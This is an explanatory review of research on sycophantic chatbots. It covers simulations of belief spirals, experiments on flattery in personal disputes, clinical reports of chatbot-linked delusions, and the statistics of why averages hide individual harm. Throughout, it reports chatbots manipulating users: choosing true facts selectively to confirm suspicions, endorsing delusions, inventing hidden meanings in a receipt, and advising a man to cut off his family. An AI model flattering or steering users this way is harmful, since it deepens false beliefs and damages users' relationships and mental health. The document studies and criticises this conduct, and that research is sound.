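### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

A second set of simulations tested whether it helps to stop the chatbot from making things up. The chatbot could report only true facts, but in sycophantic rounds it chose the one that best suited the user. Fewer users became convinced of the falsehood, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot, even at 10% sycophancy.

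A chatbot can mislead Ruth just by choosing which true facts to report. When she voices suspicion, it needs only one of its two facts to be damning. The chance of that is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. π must therefore exceed about 42% before the replies can sustain a false belief, compared with 17% if the chatbot can lie. The threshold is this much higher only because the chatbot has few facts to choose from. With ten, the chance of finding a damning one would be over 99%, so on a subject with plenty of material, a flattering chatbot that told only the truth could mislead Ruth almost as well as one that lied.

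Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a warning. She now knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it does so, and she estimates that rate, π, while learning about the friend. Spirals became much rarer at every rate, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 10% and 50%. They declined from 60% on because the chatbot agreed so often that users recognized the sycophancy. Moderate flattery is harder to detect because an honest chatbot also agrees with Ruth whenever she is right.

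Combining the two remedies did not remove the problem either. Forewarned users of the truthful chatbot still had significantly more spirals at rates of 20% and above. The truthful chatbot misled them more often than the one that invented facts, probably because selected facts are harder than invented ones to distinguish from honest reporting.

Real people may resist a sycophantic chatbot better than the ideal user modeled by Chandra and colleagues, who regard that user as an upper limit on human resistance. Their user gives every reply full weight and receives new facts in all 100 rounds. A real person might half ignore the chatbot, notice that it keeps repeating itself or be stubborn, and any of these would protect her better than reasoning perfectly from a false assumption. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or mental illness, but it can't be used to estimate how many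 people have one.

### A survey of the simulated users

Suppose a researcher surveys all 10,000 users of the fully sycophantic chatbot before and after their conversations. Beforehand, everyone is 50% confident in the falsehood. Afterwards, about half are almost 100% confident in it and the rest almost 0%, so the mean is still about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%. A researcher who compared only the means would find no change, although nearly everyone went from complete uncertainty to near certainty.

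*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar model, in which the chatbot generates examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has proposed. Users grow more confident in their hypothesis during the conversation, but the probability that they select any particular hypothesis doesn't change. The share of users choosing each answer therefore stays the same on average, so researchers would have to ask users how confident they are to detect a change.

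After 100 rounds, a comparison group using an impartial chatbot would be about 97% confident in the truth on average, 47 percentage points higher than users of the sycophantic one. The before-and-after survey doesn't show this gap because it doesn't measure what users would otherwise have learned.

The comparison works well because everyone asks about the same fact, but real users ask about different friends. If half of the friends were losing interest and half were overworked, mean suspicion would be 50% in both groups, since the impartial chatbot would correctly raise suspicion in one half and lower it in the other. To detect the harm, the researcher would have to compare each user's belief with the truth about her own friend.

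### When both sides escalate

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the sycophancy rate stays the same however the conversation goes. *Technological folie à deux* describes bidirectional belief amplification, in which both the user and the chatbot change. The chatbot's fluent, confident tone makes its validation of a user's suspicion seem like an independent opinion, so the user states the suspicion more firmly and the chatbot's next reply validates it more strongly.

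Several human tendencies could strengthen this process. People favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reason towards conclusions that comfort them. They may also come to see the chatbot as a companion, which makes its replies harder to doubt. The paper suggests the risk is higher for people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs from very little evidence, and for isolated or socially anxious people, who may replace human company with the chatbot. It acknowledges that much of this is speculative.

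In the simulation behind this account, one model played both the user and the chatbot. Each conversation began with a user whose team had gone to lunch without them. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. In a regression, paranoia in the user's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message with a coefficient of 0.45, and paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted the user's with a coefficient of 0.37. But part of the escalation came from the instructions, because the researchers had assigned the chatbot one of six personas, some meant to reinforce paranoia.

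Real chat logs provide better evidence that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* analyzed conversations of people who had developed delusions, many of which were about a chatbot being sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. But with almost 400,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless night, could also affect the messages on both sides.

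*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots in such conversations ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by telling someone that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. They often rephrased what the user had said, extended it and added that it had major implications.

### What clinicians have seen

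Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, a clinical review, argue that agreement alone does not explain such conversations. They propose an "amplification spiral" that combines three features of chatbots:

- **Language mirroring** means that the chatbot picks up the user's words and sentence structure, whether or not it agrees with what they say. The review cites an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users' own wording gradually moved towards the chatbot's.
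- **Hyperpersonalised generation** means that the chatbot produces new material from the user's own history and ideas.
- **Sycophancy** adds approval of whatever results.

One case shows the difference between the last two. A man asked ChatGPT to search a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. A merely sycophantic reply would have told him that he was right to be suspicious. According to press reports, ChatGPT also claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which gave him new things to worry about.

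The review presents the combination as a hypothesis. Separate studies support each feature, but nobody has shown that they work together to produce delusions. Augustin and colleagues use folie à deux, a psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another, only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) agrees and adds that the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases are unknown.

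Case reports can show what is possible, but they are poor evidence of cause. The review describes the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, in which the patient relapsed after returning to it. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse without the chatbot, so the case is weaker evidence than an experiment in which only chatbot use was stopped and resumed. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established causation. Severe cases are also more likely to reach doctors and journalists, and nobody knows how many heavy users had no such trouble.

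### An experiment with real quarrels

Researchers have to assign flattery at random to find out whether it causes a change. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,405 American participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, on a subject close to Ruth's.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. Across their tests, the models did so 49% more often than humans. On 2,000 "Am I the Asshole" posts with a verdict against the author, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. When users described potentially harmful conduct, including forgery and other deception, the models affirmed them in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

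Three experiments then compared replies that endorsed the user's behaviour with replies that disapproved of it. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

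| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects are differences between the endorsing and the disapproving reply, measured in points on a seven-point scale, and all are statistically significant. A friendlier tone did not change the effect on these two outcomes, and neither did telling people that they were reading AI advice. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

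The smaller effects in the live chat are probably the most realistic, since people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. But the setting was still artificial. For their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. They also screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, mostly to find participants with a conflict that was ambiguous and not too serious.

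A more important limitation is the lack of a neutral chatbot. In the live chat, scores differed by 1.03 points between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism. Endorsement could have raised the first group's scores, criticism could have lowered the second's, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbot's stance affects people's judgement, but not that a flattering chatbot leaves them worse off than no chatbot.

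### From one conversation to a lasting loop

Cheng and colleagues measured participants immediately after a single session. For a loop to last, the effect must also persist until the next conversation, and the user must come back.

The accumulation formula given earlier can overestimate the change in belief when applied to this result. If each conversation added 1.03 points to Ruth's conviction that she is right and 90% of the total survived until the next, she would end up 10.3 points higher, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect of each conversation must therefore shrink eventually. It also shrinks in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the first damning fact raises Ruth's suspicion by 10 percentage points and the third by 8. Multiplying the result of one session by the number of sessions would therefore exaggerate the danger.

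Some effects of a single conversation do last. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that dialogues with an AI model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Those dialogues were designed to correct false beliefs, so they don't show whether flattery has an equally durable effect. The experiments on attitude extremity by Rathje and colleagues, discussed later, also leave this open.

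Participants who chatted with the endorsing version rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again for similar questions. This is only a stated intention, and people who feel sure they were right may have no further questions about the quarrel.

The best evidence that repeated interaction can amplify human bias comes from experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025), summarised by Augustin and colleagues. They found that a small error in human judgement could grow as people and an AI system influenced each other over repeated rounds, and that the effect was larger than when humans interacted with each other. However, the AI systems were not chatbots, and judgements in a laboratory task are easier to shift than Ruth's opinion of a friend she has known for years. Testing whether the whole cycle occurs in ordinary chatbot use would require trials that last weeks.

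### What stops a spiral

Many spirals probably end because the user loses interest. With the model's settings, five confirmations in a row take Ruth from 50% to 88% suspicion, so if she leaves after five rounds she can't reach 99%. But the conversations most likely to do harm may also be the ones that hold people's attention. In the chat logs from people with delusions, users tended to keep chatting longer after the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest.

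Evidence from outside the conversation also helps, especially if it is strong and arrives early. Suppose Ruth learns from the friend's sister that the friend has been working nights since spring, which is 20 times as likely if the friend is overworked as if she is losing interest. After three rounds of flattery, the news lowers Ruth's suspicion from 77% to 14%. If her suspicion has already reached 99%, the same news lowers it only to 83%. Weak evidence helps much less. To offset a chatbot that always confirms her suspicion, Ruth would need more than five honest facts of the model's usual quality for every reply, because such facts point to the truth only slightly more often than to the falsehood.

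Other people supply much of this evidence, and they can also object when the user misreads it. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that existing models of delusional spirals include only the chatbot's influence, and asks whether a few well-connected people who understand the problem could stop false beliefs from spreading through a network. This protection fails if the user withdraws from other people or lets the chatbot explain away what they say. Both have happened. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him, but the spiral continued. In the chat logs, chatbots also dismissed counter-evidence.

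A chatbot could break the loop by disagreeing with the user, and companies report some progress in reducing sycophancy. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, OpenAI said that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in GPT-5, and Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. But GPT-5 was one of the 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so a low score on a company's own measure doesn't rule out frequent endorsement of users on another. Users can also avoid disagreement by changing the chatbot's instructions or starting a new conversation, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the version that took their side.

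A model that disagreed with every user would be no better, because some users are right about their friends. Cheng told the newspaper that a model can't know which parts of a prompt are wrong and has to take the user's framing at face value. The model can still ask Ruth what her friend said when she cancelled.

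## Why an average can stay still while individuals change

Chandra and colleagues' simulated users ended up almost certain of one answer or the other, yet their mean belief stayed at about 50%. The change in a group's mean is the mean of its members' changes, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the mean almost the same.

This can happen in three ways. Under cancellation, some people move up and others move down. Under dilution, too few people move to noticeably change the average. Under reshuffling, people trade places, so the mix of opinions stays the same but different people hold them. The table applies each pattern to a large group whose trust in other people starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds a push that everyone shares. The typical shift is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared shift.

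| Pattern | What happens | Mean afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards | Typical personal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Half move up by 0.5, half move down by 0.5 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| Dilution | 2% move up by 1 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Reshuffling | Everyone takes over a random other person's score | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Shared push | Everyone moves up by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

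### Cancellation

When half the group moves up by 0.5 and half moves down by 0.5, the mean stays at 0, but the standard deviation depends on who moves in which direction. If direction is unrelated to where people started, the standard deviation grows from 1 to √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12. If trusting people become more trusting and suspicious people more suspicious, it grows to 1.43. If both groups move towards the middle, it shrinks to 0.67.

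Sycophancy is a likely cause of individual changes that cancel out in an average, because a sycophantic chatbot supports each user's existing view. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the effect of sycophancy on political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy such as gun control and their certainty about it, talked briefly with a chatbot, and rated both again. Some chatbots had instructions to validate the participant's view and others to challenge it, while a control group chatted about dogs and cats.

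The validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging ones had the opposite effect. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbots increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. A chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. In the third experiment, the effect on extremity came from one-sided facts, since validation without facts made no difference to it.

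Extremity is a person's distance from the middle of the scale in either direction. An opinion poll would normally report the signed average, in which shifts for and against gun control offset each other. The preprint's abstract doesn't report a signed average, but the extremity figure limits how much it could have changed. If half the participants supported gun control and both sides became 2.68 points more extreme, the signed average would not have changed. If 60% were supporters, it would have risen by 0.6 × 2.68 − 0.4 × 2.68 = 0.54 points.

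The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even, which makes near-complete cancellation plausible. It isn't certain, because mean extremity would have risen by the same amount if supporters had moved by 5.36 points and opponents not at all, and the signed average would then have risen by the full 2.68 points. Mean extremity is also an average, but it showed the change because it measures movement relative to each person's own side.

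*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which individual changes cancelled out in the average as people's choices moved closer together. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that had either ordinary or more sycophantic instructions.

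Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people who leaned towards the higher option down by 0.113 standard deviations and those who leaned towards the lower option up by 0.103. On most tasks about half of the participants leaned each way, so the mean would move by only about 0.005 standard deviations. But the gap between the two groups narrowed by about a fifth from the 1.03 standard deviations seen when people decided alone.

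Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% wrongly predicted that the chats would push people further apart. The most likely explanation for the result is that the chatbot mentioned enough things people had overlooked to outweigh its flattery. Participants also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer.

The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on either group compared with deciding alone. But compared with the ordinary chatbot, the extra sycophancy widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations, which undid most of the convergence. The first comparison hides this effect because opposing influences on the same person can cancel, just as opposite changes in different people can.

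Neither study settles what happens to Ruth. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were mostly unfamiliar, so an adviser had a lot to add, whereas Ruth knows far more about her friend than any chatbot does. Conlon and Schwardmann's results for the two groups are also averages, so some people who leaned towards the higher option may have moved further up.

### Dilution

Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users more suspicious by a full standard deviation and affects nobody else. The mean rises by 0.02 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial of memory and profiles to detect a difference of 0.30, which is 15 times as large. To move the mean that far, each affected user would have to shift by 15 standard deviations, more than any ordinary questionnaire could record.

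The spread grows by only 1%, so it is hardly more informative than the average. The change is easiest to see among the most suspicious users. If suspicion follows a bell curve, the share of users more than two standard deviations above the original mean rises from 2.28% to 2.55%. That is an extra 27,000 people among ten million users, but fewer than three in a survey of 1,000.

The mean would also shift by 0.02 if every user became more suspicious by 0.02, which would hardly matter to anyone. The mean alone is not enough to distinguish these situations.

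Knowing in advance who is susceptible makes the effect much easier to detect. The effect is one standard deviation within the affected 2%, so a trial with a couple of dozen such people in each group would probably detect it, while a trial of unselected users would need over 50,000 per group. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot identified its 2% from clues in the text it received, so a researcher could in principle look for the same clues.

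Broad questionnaires also dilute effects. If Ruth rates her trust in ten people, and her rating of one friend falls by 3 points while the rest stay the same, her average falls by 0.3. Large surveys are likely to use a general scale of trust in others, and her score on such a scale might barely change even if that friendship ended.

### Reshuffling

A survey average can miss Ruth's growing distrust if she becomes as suspicious as a stranger used to be and the stranger becomes as trusting as she was. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) used a mathematical model to show how such offsetting changes could occur across an entire population.

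Their model concerns systems that recommend content, but a chatbot's reply can stand in for the recommendation. At each step the user's opinion becomes a weighted average of three things:

next opinion = α × starting opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

The weight α measures how strongly the user is anchored to their starting opinion, and β measures how slowly their opinion changes. The system observes only how much the user likes each recommendation, not the user's opinion, and users prefer recommendations closest to their own opinion. The system repeats whichever recommendation the user has liked best so far, except that every *T* steps it makes a random one.

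The simplest case is a system that makes one random recommendation at the start and repeats it forever. The opinion then stops changing when the next opinion equals the current one. Calling the starting opinion *x*₀, the recommendation *u* and the final opinion *x*, this means that

*x* = α*x*₀ + β*x* + (1 − α − β)*u*

Moving β*x* to the left and dividing by 1 − β gives

*x* = *w* × *x*₀ + (1 − *w*) × *u*, where *w* = α/(1 − β)

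So the long-run opinion is a weighted sum of the starting view and the recommendation, where *w* is the weight on the starting view. If α is 0.03 and β is 0.7, then *w* is 0.03/0.3 = 0.1. Suppose Ruth starts at +1, trusting her friend, and the chatbot's view is −1. Her opinion moves from 1 to 0.46, then to 0.08 and −0.18, and settles at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

Lanzetti and colleagues then consider a whole population in which starting opinions follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The recommendations come from an identical bell curve, and each person's recommendation is unrelated to their opinion. The final mean is therefore still 0, and the final standard deviation is

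σ × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

Each person shifts by (1 − *w*) × (*u* − *x*₀). The difference between two independent draws from the same bell curve has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the typical shift is (1 − *w*) × σ√2.

With *w* = 0.1 and σ = 1, the final spread is √(0.01 + 0.81) = 0.91, but the typical personal shift is 0.9 × √2 = 1.27. About 43% of people move by more than one standard deviation, and the correlation between people's starting and final positions is only 0.11. A pollster who drew a fresh sample each time would see no change in average opinion and slightly less disagreement.

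| Share the starting view keeps (*w*) | Final standard deviation | Typical personal shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The final distribution is the same at *w* = 0.9 as at *w* = 0.1, although the typical shift at *w* = 0.9 is one-ninth as large. A pollster who noticed the small fall in disagreement couldn't tell whether nearly everyone had kept their opinions or swapped them.

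People with *w* = 0.1 end up nine tenths of the way to the recommendation. That much influence might be realistic for a choice of hotel, but it seems far too high for Ruth's view of an old friend. At more plausible values of *w*, such as 0.9, the population can still look stable, but the hidden changes in individuals are small.

### How far the reshuffling result depends on its assumptions

The result holds only if recommendations are distributed like the opinions people already hold. If *w* is 0.1 and the average recommendation is 0.5 higher than the average opinion, the population mean rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which a decent survey would detect. If the averages match but the recommendations are only half as spread out as the opinions, the standard deviation of opinions falls from 1 to 0.46. Chatbots that share one model and one set of instructions could easily have a common slant or a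 narrow range of views, and either would make their influence detectable in population statistics.

The example also assumes that the recommendation is unrelated to the person, which is almost the opposite of personalisation. A mildly sycophantic chatbot's recommendations might instead be as varied as opinions and have a correlation of 0.9 with them. At *w* = 0.1, the typical shift would then fall from 1.27 to 0.40, and the final spread would rise to 0.99. The changes would be smaller but also harder to see in a survey. A chatbot that matched each opinion exactly would change nobody, because in this model people only move towards the recommendation.

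Flattery can make users more extreme only if the replies are more extreme than the users' own views. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019) study this situation in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, using nearly the same opinion rule. Their system recommends news articles that are either fully for (+1) or fully against (−1) something. A user at +0.2 clicks on 60% of the favourable articles and 40% of the others, so the system learns to show more of the favourable ones, which pull the user's opinion well above +0.2. Rossi and colleagues find that personalisation tends to make opinions more extreme. In a population with equal numbers on each side, these shifts would cancel out in the mean but widen the spread.

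All users in Lanzetti and colleagues' model share the same α and β, but this matters less than it might seem. If half the population has *w* = 0.1 and half has *w* = 0.9, and stubbornness is unrelated to opinion, the final standard deviation is still 0.91. The typical shift is also 0.91, but this figure averages people who changed a lot with people who hardly changed.

The model also leaves out contact between users. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that users of a recommendation system mostly affect each other through the system, for example when it suggests what similar people liked. That argument is less convincing for a chatbot user with friends and family. People who talk to each other often become more alike, so contact could reduce the spread and make the change visible. Contact could also undo the change, for example if Ruth's sister talked her out of her suspicion.

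The formula for *w* describes a limit case, because no real system would repeat its first random choice forever. At the opposite limit, the system draws a new random recommendation at every step. The user then averages over many contradictory recommendations, so extreme ones offset each other. With α = 0.03 and β = 0.7 as before, the final standard deviation falls to 0.39. The typical person still shifts by 0.98, but the change is now obvious in the population's distribution.

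Real systems lie between these limits, and Lanzetti and colleagues simulated that range. When α was small, the settings with the largest individual shifts again had the smallest changes in the distribution, and vice versa. This pattern faded as α increased. They scaled all results relative to the largest value, so the simulations show where hidden change is relatively greatest, not how large it would be. The model used no human data, so it shows only that individuals can change substantially while the distribution stays stable.

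### Why a perfect trial cannot count the people harmed

Measuring each person twice can show individual changes that an average hides. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 105 people tried to work out a rule about numbers with an ordinary GPT chatbot. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 22.7. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about 40% of participants became less confident.

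If a person's confidence falls after they use a chatbot, the chatbot may not be the cause. People give slightly different ratings from one moment to the next, and they may have learned something from the task itself. The chatbot's effect on one person is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both.

A randomised trial solves this problem for the average but not for the individual. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a test in which half of users do well whether they receive the old version of a product or the new one. Suppose that Ruth and thousands of others take part in such a trial, and that "doing well" means still having the friend three months later. Half of the people with the chatbot keep the friend, and so do half of those without it. Both columns below fit this result perfectly:

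| What would happen to the person | If the chatbot affects nobody | If it affects everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the friend with or without the chatbot | 50% | 0% |
| Loses the friend with or without the chatbot | 50% | 0% |
| Keeps the friend only without the chatbot (harmed) | 0% | 50% |
| Keeps the friend only with the chatbot (helped) | 0% | 50% |

Every mixture of the two columns also fits the data, so the share of people harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%. Adding participants would make the two 50% figures more precise but would not narrow this range, because each new participant also experiences only one of the two conditions.

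The range follows from a short argument. Write *p*₀ for the share who do well without the chatbot and *p*₁ for the share who do well with it. Everyone harmed would do well without the chatbot, so the share harmed can't exceed *p*₀. Everyone harmed would also do badly with it, so the share can't exceed 1 − *p*₁. And if fewer people do well with the chatbot, at least the difference must have been harmed. Therefore

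max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

The economists Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park developed bounds of this kind for treatment effects in a 2010 paper. How tight the bounds are depends on how common the outcome is. If 95% of people do well in both groups, at most 5% can have been harmed. A null result therefore limits the possible harm much more for a rare outcome such as psychosis than for a common one such as losing a friend.

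Kallus shows that researchers can use information about the participants to tighten the bounds, by calculating them separately for each kind of person and then averaging. The next table shows two invented trials, each with two equally large groups of participants. In both trials, 50% of people overall keep the friend, with or without the chatbot.

| Group | Keep the friend without the chatbot | Keep the friend with it | Share harmed |
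|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A: strong friendships | 90% | 90% | 0–10% |
| Trial A: weak friendships | 10% | 10% | 0–10% |
| Trial B: isolated users | 80% | 20% | 60–80% |
| Trial B: sociable users | 20% | 80% | 0–20% |

The average effect is zero in both trials. In trial A, the strength of the friendship predicts the outcome so well that the possible share of participants harmed narrows from 0–50% to 0–10%. In trial B, the chatbot hurts isolated users and helps sociable ones, and the range narrows to 30–50%. The chatbot therefore harmed at least 30% of participants in trial B, but a researcher who had never asked about isolation would have had no sign of this harm.

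The range of possibilities can be even wider for outcomes on a continuous scale. Suppose trust follows the same bell curve with and without the chatbot. Under Fan and Park's bounds, up to 80% of people could still have lost more than half a standard deviation of trust. For this to happen, the least trusting 20% would have to jump to the top of the scale while everyone else slipped down. Nobody would expect a chatbot to do that. The bounds only show which shares the data can't rule out, so an upper limit such as "up to 50%" is not an estimate of the actual share.

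### From groups to persons

Psychologists have long debated the related question of whether a relationship found across many people holds within any one of them. Suppose people who talk to chatbots for longer are lonelier on average. If this is because lonely people talk more, each of them might still feel less lonely after a long conversation. Ruth couldn't tell from a comparison with other users how her own evenings with the chatbot affect her.

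In *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), Peter Molenaar argued that group results are guaranteed to apply to individuals only when the process being studied is ergodic, which requires it to be the same for everyone and its statistical properties to stay constant over time. A personal feedback loop would violate both conditions, because the chatbot adapts differently to each user and each user's reactions change with their history. Group results might still apply to individuals in that case, but they wouldn't be guaranteed to.

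In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) checked how much this matters in practice. They analysed six datasets with many measurements of each participant, both across people and within each person over time. The averages agreed to some extent, but the variance around them was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. Group results can therefore be roughly right on average but misleading about how well they fit a particular person.

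The closest parallel to chatbots comes from research on teenagers and social media, which for years had mostly looked for one effect on everybody. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens and colleagues (2020) asked 63 adolescents six times a day for a week about their social media use and how they felt. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. An average would have shown a mild benefit and hidden the 10% who felt worse.

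However, 10% of 63 is only about six teenagers. The 2,155 reports average about 34 per person, so chance could have put some participants in the wrong category. The researchers also didn't assign social media use at random, and a teenager might have scrolled because a good or bad mood had already begun. The study is strong evidence for the value of following individuals, but its percentages are uncertain and cover a week of social media use, not chatbot use.

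### When everyone moves the same way

Averages work well when a chatbot pushes everybody in the same direction. In an experiment on persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) measured how much 1,500 participants agreed with a policy position before and after a conversation. Mean agreement rose from 50.06 to 60.73 on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 0.42 of the original standard deviation, and the spread grew by only 5%. This change is easy to see without individual records, though the chatbot may not have caused all of it, because the figures compare the whole sample before and after rather than with people who had no persuasive conversation.

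The scoring helped reveal the chatbots' influence because participants rated the position that the researchers had assigned to them. If half of the chatbots in such an experiment argued for a tax and half against it, mean support for the tax might not change, even though every chatbot was persuasive. Measuring movement towards each chatbot's position can reveal influence that is hidden when researchers measure movement towards one end of a common scale.

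Sycophancy can also show up in a plain average if everyone wants to hear the same thing. Flattery moves people in opposite directions on gun control, but most people like being told that they are clever. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic chatbots led participants to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Even a clear average effect can include people who moved the other way. If 80% of users move 0.5 standard deviations towards the chatbot's view and 20% move 0.2 away from it, the mean still shifts by 0.36. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found hints of such a split among 336 participants who talked with chatbots that argued from political values. The chatbots significantly changed attitudes overall. But the transcripts suggested that they mainly persuaded moderates,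 while some people with extreme views defended those views more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers present this as a prediction for others to test.

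## What long-running experiments with chatbot users have found

Since 2025, several research groups have run randomised trials in which people talk with a chatbot repeatedly over five days to four weeks. These trials are closer to Ruth's situation than a single conversation is, because participants return to a chatbot that may already have influenced them. Memory seems the feature most likely to sustain a personal loop, but so far it has made little difference to average outcomes. Making the chatbot warmer or more flattering has had larger, though mostly modest, effects.

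### What memory and profiles changed

Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial on relationship advice compared a chatbot with memory, a chatbot with a fixed profile from an intake survey, and a control chatbot with neither. Each day the chatbot introduced a topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, then let the participant lead. Of the 1,107 people who started, 999 completed all five sessions, and drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the three groups. Participants noticed the personalisation, rating the memory chatbot 0.80 points more personalised than the control on a seven-point scale, and the profile chatbot 0.94 points more.

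The researchers preregistered their main outcomes, meaning they publicly recorded them and the planned analysis in advance. A study with enough outcomes will turn up some differences by chance, and without such a record nobody can tell afterwards which ones the researchers were looking for. They also corrected their tests of these outcomes for the number of comparisons. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

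| Preregistered outcome | Measure | Memory, compared with no personalisation | Profile, compared with no personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Choice among seven pictures of overlapping circles | −0.05 after the first session, then +0.03 per session | +0.11, then −0.02 per session |
| Self-reported disclosure | Agreement that the day's conversation was intimate or deep | −0.11, then +0.04 per session | +0.01, then −0.01 per session |
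| Over-reliance | Impossible suggestions accepted, out of ten | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Comfort asking the chatbot for advice | Seven-point scale | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information | Seven-point scale | +0.08 | +0.14 |

The over-reliance test is the hardest to interpret. Participants listed uses for a paperclip and could open a window of suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Everyone got the same prewritten suggestions, so the test mainly measures whether trust built up in conversations about relationships carries over to an unrelated task. It is weak evidence of whether Ruth would follow bad advice about her friend.

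The groups did differ on one preregistered outcome, how comfortable people felt asking others for personal advice. After five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts than they had before. The profile group showed no such decline for friends and experts. Its advantage over the control group was 0.30 points for experts, which remained significant after correction, and 0.25 points for friends, which did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and therefore less like a substitute for a person. But they had planned to analyze each kind of adviser separately and switched to a joint analysis, so this result deserves less confidence than one from the planned analysis. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots caused the decline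 in the control and memory groups.

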